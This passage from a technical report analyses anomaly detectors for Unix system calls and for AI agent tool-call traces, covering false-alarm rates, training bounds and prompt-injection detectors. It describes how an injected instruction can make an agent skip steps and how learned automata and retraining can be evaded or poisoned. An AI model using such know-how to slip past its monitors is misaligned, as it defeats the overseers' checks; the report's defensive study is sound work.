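With *q* = 0.1% and *n* = 50, this is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. In the example with 10,000 sessions a day, that means nearly 490 false alarms a day. To get down to one a day, the detector could wrongly flag only about two calls in a million.

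Errors in real traces tend to cluster, so they affect fewer traces. At an average error rate of 0.1% per call, the share of 50-call traces affected could range from 0.1%, if every call in those traces were an error, to 5%, if no trace contained more than one error.

The choice of unit can therefore make a false positive rate look acceptable or far too high. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, recorded every system call on his home computer for a day and counted 237 million. If Axelsson's target of one in 100,000 applied to single calls, it would allow about 2,400 false flags a day on that one machine. Axelsson judged that the hidden Markov model and RIPPER came close to his target in the tests by Warrender and colleagues, but those tests used calls and windows as units, while his target used events of ten audit records.

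### Blocked tasks in an agent

When a detector blocks what it flags, false alarms cause legitimate tasks to fail. Liu measured this in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) for fifteen detectors that screen the text returned by an agent's tools for planted instructions. These detectors read content and ignore the order of calls, so their error rates can't be used to estimate an automaton's. But an automaton's errors on single items add up to failed tasks in the same way.

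Liu used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls for 97 tasks without a language model or any attack, so all 339 outputs were benign. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs.

ProtectAI v2, a classifier from 2024, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. With about 3.5 outputs per task, it would have stopped about 71% if its errors had been independent. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% of the outputs but would have stopped only 53.6% of the tasks, because more of its errors fell within the same tasks. Many of the flagged outputs were trivial. For example, another detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a banking tool's message that a password had been updated.

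The fifteen detectors flagged widely different shares of the AgentDojo outputs. JasperLS flagged 78.5%, while Horizon-Labs, which was trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none. Error rates on ordinary text did not reliably predict error rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but a far higher share of tool outputs.

A detector can wrongly stop none of the 97 tasks in a test and still raise many false alarms in use. One that wrongly stops 3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of getting that result. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of benign outputs and would have stopped 1.6% of tasks. With 10,000 tasks a day, it would stop 160 legitimate tasks at that rate. A live agent might complete some of them another way, but Liu replayed fixed calls and so could not test this.

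### How many traces are enough?

A learned automaton raises a false alarm whenever a legitimate session takes a step that never appeared in the training traces. Cho and colleagues' bound on the number of traces needed, quoted earlier, takes four steps to derive. Suppose legitimate behaviour has *r* transitions, each of which occurs in a randomly chosen trace with probability at least *p*.

1. One trace lacks a given transition with probability at most 1 − *p*.
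2. If the traces are independent, *N* of them all lack it with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most e^(−*pN*).
3. The probability that at least one of the *r* transitions is missing is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, *r* · e^(−*pN*).
4. To keep this at or below *d*, it is enough that *N* ≥ (1/*p*) · ln(*r*/*d*).

The earlier figure of 693 traces is 100 × ln(1,020), calculated from *r* = 51, *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.05. Doubling the number of transitions, *r*, adds only 69 traces, while halving *p* doubles the number of traces required.

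The procedure Cho and colleagues use also deletes most transitions that occurred only once in training, to remove one-off digressions. A legitimate transition may therefore have to occur twice to be kept. If it never occurs more than once in the same trace, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 920 traces instead of 693.

A bigger difficulty is that *p* is the frequency of the rarest legitimate transition, and an operator can't measure the frequency of a step that has not yet occurred. The effect on false alarms is easier to estimate. A step that occurs in a fraction *p* of traces is still missing after *N* traces with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, in which case it triggers an alarm in a fraction *p* of later traces. Its expected contribution to the false positive rate is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)^*N*. This is largest when *p* is close to 1/*N*, and after 693 traces it is at most 0.053%.

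Twenty such rare steps would together cause false alarms on about 1% of traces, the same rate that above produced 100 false alarms for each real one. The method would need about 74,000 training traces to bring the expected rate down to 0.01% whatever the frequencies of those twenty steps.

These calculations assume that the training traces are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones. But sessions from the same day share users, tasks and software, and new behaviour tends to arrive in bursts, as it did in the lpr profiles. Some legitimate work also follows a schedule. A job that runs every Sunday may account for 1% of a week's traces, but a thousand traces collected from Monday to Saturday contain none of it. The 11% increase that Cho and colleagues measured for dependent traces does not cover this case, because the traces cannot include work that happened outside the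 collection period.

Somayaji encountered this problem with pH, his extension to the Linux kernel. On his home computer, he let pH treat a profile as complete after two days without change. Over 22 days, 21 programs produced large clusters of anomalies. Four were running weekly maintenance jobs, two were involved in backups, and he had used the other 15 in new ways. On three other machines he required a week without change, which is just long enough to include weekly jobs.

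### When normal behaviour changes

Even a complete profile goes out of date when legitimate behaviour changes, a problem known as concept drift. In December 2001, Somayaji bought a printer whose software needed a new version of the C library, code that almost every Unix program shares. Almost every program on his computer then behaved anomalously, so he had to cancel monitoring for all of them.

Smaller changes also caused alarms. A new graphical tool ran the disk-space program `df` with options he didn't normally use, and pH slowed `df` down. When he removed a scheduled job, pH slowed down the scheduler. Security updates usually caused no anomalies, because his Linux distribution, Debian, changed as little code as possible when fixing flaws.

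Retraining on recent traces can correct for drift, but those traces may include attacks. An automaton already has every transition in the traces it accepts, so retraining on them adds nothing new. New legitimate transitions can only come from flagged traces, which also include every attack the detector has caught. In the example with 10,000 sessions, someone would have to find the one attack among about 101 flagged sessions before adding the other 100 to the training data.

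If that person misses the attack, the automaton learns its transitions and accepts the same attack next time. Deleting transitions that occurred only once offers some protection, but an attacker can repeat the action, possibly on purpose, and the rule also removes rare legitimate steps. Axelsson lists the possibility of teaching the detector that illegitimate activity is normal among the basic problems of anomaly detection. A later section gives measurements of the resources needed to update an agent's profile.

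### Thresholds, clusters and human review

If a detector produces a score, the operator can raise the threshold until false alarms become tolerable, but how many attacks it still catches depends on the detector. In Liu's tests on AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three-quarters of the injected outputs and flagged 20% of the benign ones. At thresholds that flagged only 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected ones and Horizon-Labs caught 82.2%. Liu set the 1% thresholds on the same benign outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors.

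A plain automaton has no such threshold, since a transition either exists or does not. The operator can instead count mismatches that occur close together, as stide does. If each benign call has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, requiring two flagged calls in a 50-call trace instead of one reduces the share of benign traces that set off an alarm from 4.9% to 0.12%. The improvement is smaller for window detectors, because a single unfamiliar call can cause several mismatches.

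Counting also delays detection and hides attacks that cause very few mismatches. Somayaji tested a back door in `su`, the program for switching to another user account, that produced only one anomalous sequence. Another back door, in the remote login program `ssh`, produced anomalies up to 35 calls apart, so a count over the last 20 calls could fail to include them together. He therefore counted anomalies over the last 128 calls, which also lets more unrelated false alarms add up.

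Human reviewers can judge context that the profile lacks, but their time is limited. At five minutes each, 100 false alarms a day take more than eight hours to review. Acting on every alarm is costly when few users are attackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma and proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms.

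### Slowing a program down

pH gives people time to decide by slowing suspicious programs down instead of stopping them. It checks each system call against a profile of lookahead pairs and counts the anomalous calls among the process's last 128. If the count *c* is above zero, pH delays each call by

0.01 × 2^*c* seconds

One anomaly delays each call by 0.02 seconds, which a user will hardly notice. Ten anomalies delay each call by about ten seconds, and twenty by nearly three hours. If the program returns to normal behaviour, the old anomalies drop out of the count and the program speeds up again. A user who recognises a false alarm can also tell pH to accept the program's behaviour, and the program then carries on.

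Somayaji ran pH on four machines. Its false positives depended strongly on how people used them.

| Machine | Days when pH could respond | Programs with a stable profile at the end | Anomalies a day | User interventions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somayaji's home computer | 20 | 161 of 528 | 53.1 | 2.45 |
| Single-user office computer | 18 | 72 of 279 | 31.3 | 0.45 |
| University mail and web server | 66 | 105 of 823 | 21.8 | 0.61 |
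| School web server | 75 | 62 of 213 | 6.3 | 0.20 |

The home computer had more than 20 anomalies for each intervention, so most false alarms required no action. The school web server needed an intervention only once every five days. Its work was regular, and hardly anyone used it interactively. At the university, an administrator made some of the 40 interventions by mistake, and without those the rate falls from 0.61 to 0.37 interventions a day.

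These figures are low partly because pH raised alarms only for programs whose profiles had stopped changing, which were less than a third of the programs on every machine. On the home computer, the remote login server sshd never had a stable profile during the 22 days, although an outside attacker might well target it. The four machines needed 112 interventions over about 178 days of operation, yet by the time Somayaji wrote, pH had not responded to any attack outside his own tests.

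Delays alone stopped only two of the nine attacks in Somayaji's summary, some of them assessed from old recordings. An intruder may need only one unusual call to `execve`, which replaces the running program with another, and a delay of 0.02 seconds will not prevent that. pH can therefore suspend `execve` for two days once a process has reached a set number of anomalies, which stopped another six of the attacks.

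The runs in the table used a limit of ten anomalies, which almost never triggered a suspension. To catch buffer overflows and back doors, Somayaji had to lower the limit to one. In a two-week run on his home computer with this setting, he intervened 1.56 times a day, or 1.15 times excluding his own experiments. Only 80 of 1,467 programs had stable profiles at the time. Each mistake was also more serious, because a suspended program does nothing until someone releases it.

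pH also tries to adapt to new behaviour without learning attacks. If a profile accumulates more than 30 anomalies in total, pH assumes that normal behaviour has changed, stops checking the program and resumes training. If more than 12 anomalies occur within 128 calls, pH assumes an attack and erases the recent training data, but keeps using the old profile. Widely spaced anomalies therefore lead to forgiveness, while dense clusters lead to continued delays.

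The one attack in the summary that pH could not stop, *lprcp*, shows the weakness of this rule. Most of its roughly 1,000 print jobs produce only two anomalies each. After about 15 jobs, the total would pass 30 and pH would stop checking lpr, so the attacker could finish. Raising the limit to 2,500 would keep the delays active, but Somayaji estimated that they would hold up the attack for less than an hour.

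An attacker can also use the delays to disrupt the system. Somayaji notes that random data sent to a web server could make it behave unusually, so that pH slows it down for legitimate visitors. Automatically restarting the server would help, although the server would refuse some connections during each restart. If the disruption continues, the administrator may switch pH off, and the attacker can then exploit a real vulnerability without interference. Somayaji suggests adding the harmless behaviour to the profile and keeping pH running, which requires an administrator who can tell which behaviour is harmless.

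## What can a model of call order not see?

However much data a detector learns from, it cannot separate two traces that are identical in its alphabet. Suppose a program makes the same three calls in two different runs:

`open, write, close`

Two runs of a program can make the same system calls in the same order but do different things. Suppose the program adds a line to its log file in the first run and changes `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts, in the second. Sekar and Uppuluri (1999), in *Synthesizing Fast Intrusion Prevention/Detection Systems from High-Level Specifications*, used this contrast to explain why a monitor meant to prevent intrusions needs the arguments of calls. A profile of call names accepts both runs or rejects both, and longer windows, more states or probabilities make no difference. The same problem arises when a program sends its data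 to a different address, or sends different data to the usual one.

Shu and colleagues formalize this loss of information. A precise trace lists every instruction that a program executes, with its arguments. A monitor records only part of it, such as the names of system calls. They define a detector's precision as the average number of precise traces that produce the same recorded trace, so a lower number is better. Leaving out the arguments raises this number, and a better model of the same recorded traces cannot recover what the monitor discarded. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues also observe that a detector's capabilities depend largely on its data.

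Sending data to a different destination sometimes changes the number of calls, even when it doesn't change their order. *Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (Yoon, Mohan and colleagues, 2015) studies an embedded program that repeatedly uploads an image. An extra upload to another server can consist entirely of familiar short sequences, so the detector counts how often each system call occurs in a whole run and compares the counts with those of normal runs. It gives more weight to calls whose counts hardly vary. The extra upload changes the counts, but redirecting the usual upload to another server would not. The method also needs a program that repeats much the same task with little user interaction.

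### Learning which values are normal

A more direct remedy is to record the arguments and learn which values are normal. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues proposed this for system calls in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments* (2003), and Mutz, Valeur and colleagues developed it further in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006). Their detector uses four models and has a separate profile for each system call in each program. It ignores the order of calls.

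The first measures the length of a string, such as a file name. If the training strings have mean length μ and variance σ², a longer string of length *l* gets the score

*p*(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²

The score comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can lie far from its mean. With a mean of 20 characters and a variance of 25, a name of 40 characters scores 0.06 and one of 220 characters scores 0.0006. Very long names are suspicious because attackers often hide code in them.

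A second model sorts the frequencies of the characters in a string from highest to lowest, without recording which characters they belong to. In `passwd`, one character makes up a third of the string and four others a sixth each. The sorted frequencies tend to decline gradually in file names, while injected code may repeat one character many times or use all characters about equally.

The third model learns the structure of strings with a finite automaton. Before learning, the program replaces each letter or digit with its type and reduces runs of the same type to one symbol, so `/etc/passwd` becomes slash, lowercase, slash, lowercase. The learner then merges states of the automaton as long as this increases the probability of the training strings given the automaton, multiplied by the probability of the automaton itself, which is higher for smaller automata.

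The fourth model checks whether an argument takes only a few distinct values. If the number of distinct values levels off during training, the detector stores them and reports any new one. This suits arguments such as user IDs and the flags that determine how a program opens a file.

A Bayesian network combines the four scores into a probability that the call is anomalous, taking into account how the scores depend on one another. For example, it gives the character frequencies less weight when the string is short. Adding up the scores instead produced about twice as many false alarms when both methods were set to catch every attack.

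Mutz and colleagues compared the detector with four others on the 1999 Lincoln Laboratory data. They trained on two weeks without attacks and tested on two later weeks, which contained 25 buffer overruns against four programs.

| Detector | Missed attacks (of 25) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Windows of system calls | 3 | 208 |
| Recent calls without their order | 3 | 116 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2 | 179 |
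| Clustering | 12 | 158 |
| Argument models | 0 | 39 |

The argument models detected the three attacks that windows missed and raised less than a fifth as many false alarms. Discarding the order of calls also reduced false alarms by 44% and missed no additional attacks. The paper describes the 39 false alarms as program traces in one place and as system calls in another, so their unit is uncertain. If they are calls, the false-alarm rate is about 0.03%.

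The test suited the argument models because Mutz and colleagues chose what to measure by examining known attacks, and buffer overruns tend to leave long or strange strings in arguments. They also left out attacks that used misconfigured access settings to obtain secret information, because these look like ordinary use.

On their group's own mail server, they trained the detector for two days and ran it for five. It raised 15 false alarms in 496,255 calls, or three a day. This is about three per 100,000 calls, a tenth of the rate on the Lincoln Laboratory data. The auditing tool recorded only selected calls, such as those that open files, run programs or change permissions. Monitoring about 3,000 of these calls a second raised processor load from 40% to 58%. A busy file server made only 210 a second, and its users noticed no delay.

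Mutz and colleagues assume that an attack will affect the arguments of system calls and that the resulting values will differ substantially from normal ones. The second assumption can fail in the example above. If the program's log is `/tmp/log`, its name has the same structure as `/etc/passwd` after letters are replaced. The length and character models might distinguish the two names, but only if the program's other file names vary little.

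### Relations between the arguments of different calls

A value can also be normal but wrong for the current run. The archiving program tar, for instance, packs the files in whatever directory the user specifies. A profile of file names raises a false alarm when someone archives a new directory, yet it accepts files from any directory in the training data, even if the user did not specify that directory this time. A rule that every file must lie within the specified directory avoids both errors.

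*Dataflow anomaly detection* (Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar, 2006) presents a method that learns such rules from traces. It looks for relations between the arguments of different calls and adds them to an existing model of call order. Viswanath's slide presentation on this work, also titled *Dataflow Anomaly Detection*, lists several of these relations: two arguments are equal, one contains the other, or two file names share a directory or an extension. The method also learns rules about single arguments, such as a fixed set of permitted values.

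The model of call order makes these rules more accurate. In one of the presentation's examples, a program opens `/etc/passwd` for reading at one point in its code and `/tmp/out` for writing at another. A profile that pools all `open` calls and learns each argument separately would also accept opening `/etc/passwd` for writing, because the file name and the mode are each familiar. Separate rules for the two places in the code let the detector flag this combination. *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls* (Mutz, Robertson and colleagues, 2007) also ties its argument models to the context in which the program makes a call.

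Bhatkar and colleagues report that checking relations over time detected many attacks that earlier approaches missed. They particularly targeted attacks on security-critical data, which can change a value in memory without altering the order of calls, and attacks that exploit symbolic links or the short time between two operations on a file. Relations also support guarantees. For example, tar reads only files within the specified directory as long as it obeys the learned rule.

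When training coverage is limited, a relation between arguments may hold throughout training by coincidence. Suppose that each of 100 pairs of arguments satisfies some relation in 99% of normal runs, independently of the others. After 100 training runs, about 37 of these relations would look like rules, and about 31% of later normal runs would break at least one and cause a false alarm. The monitor also has to store earlier arguments for comparison, unlike a detector that checks only call names.

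Even a detector with all these rules may ignore what a program reads or writes. Cavallaro and Sekar (2011) note that earlier system-call detectors did not examine the arguments of operations such as `read` and `write`. Their own detector, TEAD, uses taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the program. TEAD can therefore take into account both where data came from and which file or connection the program used.

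### Conditions written by hand

Sekar and Uppuluri had people write the conditions instead of learning them from traces. Their rules describe sequences of system calls, put conditions on the arguments and specify a response, such as making a call fail. One rule for fingerd, a server that gives out information about users, blocks any attempt to open a file for writing or to read a file that isn't on a short list.

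Other rules depend on earlier events. The server ftpd first runs with administrator powers and later acts for the user who has logged in. One rule stores that user's ID, and another requires ftpd to switch to it permanently before running any other program, which could otherwise regain administrator powers. A detector that checks only call names can verify that the switch comes first, but not that ftpd switches to the right user.

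Sekar and Uppuluri enforce such rules with an extended finite automaton, which can store values in variables. Each transition has a condition on the call's arguments and the stored values, and may store new values. Dang's guards for agents are similar conditions, learned from traces. A later section examines how well argument checks work for agents.

Variables can make an automaton take a lot of computation to run. If the rules have total size *N* and use *k* variables with *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ possible values, the monitor may have to track up to about *N* · *n*₁ · … · *n*ₖ situations at each call. It had to track very few in Sekar and Uppuluri's tests on three servers, where only two of the rules needed stored values within a pattern and fewer than five copies of the automaton were active at any time.

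Matching the rules added 1–2% to running time. Intercepting the calls added about 30% to the time for each system call and 2–30% to a program's total processor time. Programs that mostly compute were at the lower end, and those that constantly read and write files were at the upper end. Any system-call detector has the interception overhead, so the conditions themselves add little.

Sekar and Uppuluri wrote the ftpd rules from its manual and general knowledge of Unix, without focusing on known vulnerabilities. They say the rules still cover most of those vulnerabilities. Their experiments measured speed and automaton size, not false alarms. Rules like these can block legitimate work if their author overlooks something, and Sekar and Uppuluri usually had to watch the server in typical use to correct a specification.

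### What a finite automaton cannot count

Call arguments are missing because the model's alphabet leaves them out. The form of the model imposes a separate limit, even if the monitor records every relevant event. For example, a function might call itself to search nested folders while a monitor records `enter` each time the function starts and `return` each time it finishes. Folders can be nested to any depth, but the number of returns can never exceed the number of entries.

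No finite automaton can accept all the correct traces and reject all the others. Suppose that an automaton has *m* states.

1. Take the *m* + 1 traces that consist of 0, 1, 2, …, *m* entries and nothing else. Since there are only *m* states, two of these traces must lead to the same state. Let them have *i* and *j* entries, with *i* smaller than *j*.
2. A trace with *j* entries followed by *j* returns is correct, so the automaton must allow *j* returns from that state.
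3. It therefore also accepts *i* entries followed by *j* returns, which has more returns than entries.

A finite automaton can avoid this error by having one state for each depth up to some maximum, but it then raises a false alarm when a user has a deeper folder. A pushdown automaton's stack has no such maximum.

Real programs have limited memory, so the difference between a finite automaton and one with a stack is partly a matter of size. If a recursive function can be called from two places and each return must go to the right one, a finite automaton needs 2,047 states to track calls up to ten levels deep and about two million for twenty levels, while a stack needs only one item per level.

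Shu and colleagues use differences of this kind to rank detectors by the class of language that they can express.

| Level | What the model can check | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-4, restricted regular | Single events | One system call, with or without arguments | Ignores order |
| L-3, regular | Steps from one state to the next | Windows, finite automata, hidden Markov models | Cannot match calls and returns at unlimited depth |
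| L-2, context-free | Nested calls and returns | VtPath, the Dyck model | Cannot check general relations between distant events |
| L-1, context-sensitive | Relations between distant events | A restricted model of which function calls occur together | Too expensive to build in full |

For example, a server that must answer any number of waiting requests in the order they arrive needs an L-1 model. A stack would reverse the order because it returns the latest item first.

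A model's level does not depend on how it chooses which traces to accept. VtPath learns its paths from normal runs, while the related model VPStatic takes them from the program's code, but both are L-2 models. Adding probabilities does not change the level either, so a hidden Markov model is at the same level as a plain finite automaton.

Shu and colleagues prove that a more expressive model can detect more in principle. Their proof takes two executions that only the more expressive detector can distinguish, and labels one normal and the other an attack. It does not show how often real attacks are ones that only the more expressive detector can distinguish from normal runs. Adding arguments does not change a detector's level, but they accept that an L-3 detector with arguments may catch more attacks than an L-2 detector without them. In the extreme case of the log file and `/etc/passwd`,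 a pushdown model of call names cannot tell the two runs apart, but an L-4 list of permitted files can.

Sekar and Uppuluri say that variables let their rules express relations beyond context-free languages, such as matching each `close` to its `open`. This is compatible with treating the rules as regular in theory if each variable has a finite number of values. For example, an automaton that stores one of 65,536 user IDs is equivalent to a plain finite automaton with up to 65,536 copies of each state. However, no learner could build that plain automaton one state at a time from ordinary traces.

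The most precise detector theoretically possible would distinguish any two executions that the program itself can distinguish. Shu and colleagues show that this requires a linear bounded automaton, a general-purpose computer with limited memory, and that nobody can build such a detector efficiently for real programs. A standing objection since the early 2000s is that an attacker who knows the profile may be able to stay within it, and Shu and colleagues believe no practical detector can fully prevent this. More precise models also need more detailed records. Shu and colleagues estimate that recording a program's internal function calls can more than double its running time.

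## Do an AI agent's tool calls have a structure that an automaton can learn?

An agent's tool calls follow patterns that an automaton can learn, especially if the agent has a narrow job. Part of the pattern comes from the log's format, in which a result follows every call. For some agents, the most widely tested automaton checks little more than whether each call is followed by a result.

### A process and an agent compared

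The main difference between a Unix process and an agent is that a language model chooses the agent's next call. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a definition of agents as programs in which a language model's outputs control the workflow. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes this control more exactly. One function turns the agent's current state into a prompt, and the model responds with text. A second function, which the paper calls the harness, computes the next state from the old state and this text. Both functions are deterministic, so only the model's text generation can be random. In everyday use, "harness" means all the software around the model, which writes the prompts and runs the tools.

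| | Unix process | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About 180 system calls in the 1990s, of which sendmail normally used 53 | 6 to 42 symbols in twelve public data sets |
| Length of a trace | Up to millions of calls | About 9 to 63 symbols on average in seven of those data sets |
| What chooses the next call | Fixed code | A language model, within the limits of the harness |
| Effect of input text | Selects a branch in the code, unless an exploit adds new code | Can lead the model to request any available tool |
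| What makes a profile outdated | New software versions, settings or uses | The same, plus new prompts, tools or models |

Forrest and colleagues assumed that a program makes its calls in a locally consistent order because its code does not change. In an agent, this assumption holds only for the steps that the harness controls. The order of the tool calls otherwise depends on the model, the prompt and the task, so it is regular only if these lead to similar choices each time.

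Their other assumption was that an attack produces some unfamiliar short sequence. Many attacks on Unix programs did so because they ran foreign code. An indirect prompt injection adds no code and uses the agent's existing tools. It produces an unfamiliar sequence only if the attacker needs an order of calls that normal tasks don't use. This is more likely for an agent that handles refunds than for one that writes software.

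Choosing programs with narrow jobs and giving each configuration its own profile both work well for agents too. An agent's configuration includes the model, which a provider may replace without any change to the operator's code. Deriving the automaton from code, as Wagner and Dean did, is less useful for agents. If the harness lets the model call any tool at any time, an automaton derived from the harness accepts tool calls in any order.

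Short traces give a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm in each session, but they also contain less training data. Forrest and colleagues obtained 1.5 million system calls from 112 email messages, while 2,000 traces from a software-engineering agent, at about 56 symbols each, contain only about 112,000.

### Merging states by the last symbol

Cho and colleagues learned automata from twelve public data sets of agent traces. They turned each message into one symbol, so the traces include user messages and tool results as well as tool calls. The symbol for a tool call is the function's name. For any other message, it is an action tag or command if the message contains one, and otherwise the sender's role and the type of content.

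The learner then builds a prefix tree. Their worked example has five symbols:

`user, search, edit, search, execute`

The tree for this trace has six states, including the start. The agent reaches two of them by `search`, once after `user` and once after `edit`. The learner merges all states that the same symbol leads to, so these two become one:

| Current state | Possible next symbols |
|---|---|
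| start | `user` |
| `user` | `search` |
| `search` | `edit`, `execute` |
| `edit` | `search` |
| `execute` | – |

The path from `search` to `edit` and back is now a loop, so the automaton accepts any number of edits. Finally, the learner deletes each transition that occurred only once in the training set, unless it is the only one leaving its state. If this trace occurs at least twice, all five transitions remain.

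Each state is the latest symbol, so the automaton stores only which symbols can start a trace and which pairs can be adjacent. Counting adjacent pairs would produce the same result without a prefix tree. Apart from the deletion of rare transitions, this is the window automaton described earlier, with a window of two. Process-mining researchers call it a directly-follows graph. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions match those of a simple pair model to within 0.0009 bits per symbol on all twelve data sets.

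The automaton cannot distinguish the first search from the second. It accepts `user, search, execute` even though in every training run the agent edited something before executing. If the edit were a security check, the automaton would not detect that the agent had skipped it.

Cho and colleagues prove that their automaton always has one more state than there are symbols. The abstract of their conference paper calls it "provably minimal", but it isn't the smallest automaton that accepts the same traces. In the example, only `search` can follow either `user` or `edit`, so merging those two states wouldn't change which traces the automaton accepts.

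### Replay on new traces

Cho and colleagues trained on 80% of each data set and tested on the rest. Nine data sets have labels suitable for predicting outcomes:

| Data set | Agent's work | Traces | States | AUROC for predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Web navigation | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Varied, for safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
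| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Software engineering | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Software engineering | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

The other three data sets produced automata with 7 to 9 states. Replay fitness, the share of a trace's symbols that fit the automaton, averaged at least 0.997 on new traces from every data set. This is useful because whole traces rarely repeat. The 2,000 SWE-agent traces follow 1,730 different paths, so a detector that accepted only exact copies of training traces would flag most new ones.

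However, a permissive model can easily achieve high replay fitness. EDSM, one of the comparison methods, merged everything into a single state that accepts any order, and its fitness was a perfect 1.000. Stricter models scored lower. The k-tails method with *k* = 2, which compares the next two symbols before merging states, produced a model with 732 states on the airline data and a fitness of only 0.773.

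To show that their automata are not too permissive, Cho and colleagues tested them on invalid traces. On the eight labelled data sets of real traces, which exclude the synthetic SWE-smith, the automata rejected every random trace and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. Random traces are an easy test, because even an automaton that allowed half of all possible pairs of consecutive symbols would accept a random 50-symbol trace with a probability of only about (1/2)⁴⁹.

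Changes to a single symbol are a harder test. On seven data sets, the automata rejected 90–100% of traces with an inserted symbol, 77–100% of those with a substituted symbol, and only 61–98% of those with a deleted symbol. On the telecom data, they accepted 39% of traces with a missing step, which is the kind of trace an agent produces when it skips an identity check.

### Regular tools or a regular log?

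Cho and colleagues also measured how much the previous symbol helps to predict the next one. On the three data sets they examined, knowing the previous symbol reduced the entropy, or average uncertainty in bits, by 51–68%:

| Data set | No context | Previous symbol known | Previous two known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| SWE-smith | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

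They conclude that an agent's previous action largely determines its next one. But for SWE-agent, most of the reduction arises simply because commands alternate with the environment's replies. The log records every reply as the same symbol, `user:text`, which makes up about half of the symbols in SWE-agent's traces.

Suppose that commands and replies alternate perfectly and that the agent chooses each command without regard to earlier ones. The previous symbol then determines whether the next is a command or a reply, which removes 1 of the 2.16 bits of entropy per symbol. The remaining 1.16 bits are the average of 2.32 bits after a reply, when the agent chooses a command, and zero after a command, when a reply is certain. Alternation alone therefore reduces the entropy by 46%, which is most of the 51% reduction that Cho and colleagues measured.

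It also explains why the automaton rejects shuffled traces. The SWE-agent automaton never allows two replies in a row. In a trace with 28 commands and 28 replies, a random shuffle has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of separating all the replies. The automaton will therefore reject nearly every shuffled trace, even if it allows the commands in any order. A better test would shuffle only the commands and leave the replies in place.

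The replies also remove information that the detector needs. The customer-service agent from the start of this report normally calls `read_ticket`, `write_summary` and `send_email`. If the log also records results, its normal trace is:

`read_ticket, result, write_summary, result, send_email, result`

An injected instruction makes the agent send the email immediately:

`read_ticket, result, send_email`

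The automaton accepts this trace because `result` follows `read_ticket` and `send_email` follows `result` in the normal trace. Its state after a result doesn't depend on which tool produced that result. If the log omits results, the automaton rejects the pair `read_ticket, send_email` because it doesn't occur in the normal trace.

The automata for tau2-bench probably have this weakness. One state in the retail automaton allows 16 of the 18 symbols to come next, and one in the airline automaton allows 15 of 17. These are probably the states for tool results, since many pairs of states have transitions in both directions, as a tool call and its result would.

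SWE-agent's commands have an order that a better model could learn. Knowing the previous two symbols instead of one reduces the entropy from 1.06 to 0.80 bits. Because commands and replies alternate, the extra symbol is usually the previous command. A recurrent neural network needed 0.51 bits per symbol on these data, compared with 1.07 for the automaton, although the two tests used different splits. An operator could give the automaton some of this information by removing the replies or using a longer window.

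### Does the harness matter more than the model?

An automaton would be much more practical if it stayed valid when the operator changed language models. Cho and colleagues argue that the harness and tasks shape the structure of an agent's behaviour more than the model does. Their evidence comes from tau2-bench, where GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the same tasks.

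One automaton built from all four models' traces replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. This is weak evidence that the models share a structure, because merging states never removes a path that occurred in training. An automaton trained on enough traces from each of four very different models would also accept all four.

A more informative test is to build the automaton from one model's traces and replay another's:

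| Suite | Fitness on the same model | Average fitness on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Retail | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Telecom | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The models share many transitions, but the drop on the airline data could mean anything from a few alarms to an alarm in almost every session. The airline test traces averaged about 25 symbols, so a loss of 3.8% could come from 4% of traces failing completely or from one missing transition in each of about 95% of them. A detector that blocks calls would need new training data in the second case, but might not in the first.

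The experiment also does not separate the influence of the harness from that of the tasks, since both stayed the same. The harness makes a result follow every tool call, so some agreement between the models is inevitable. Comparing the two influences would also require running the same model on the same tasks with different harnesses. The four models date from the first half of 2025, and three come from one company. Cho and colleagues leave transfer to other domains and types of agent for future work.

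### Failed tasks and the surprise score

Cho and colleagues trained their automata on failed runs as well as successful ones, so the automata are not profiles of normal behaviour in the sense used for Unix programs. Failures make up 1,666 of the 2,000 SWE-agent traces. Replay fitness therefore distinguishes failure from success no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50.

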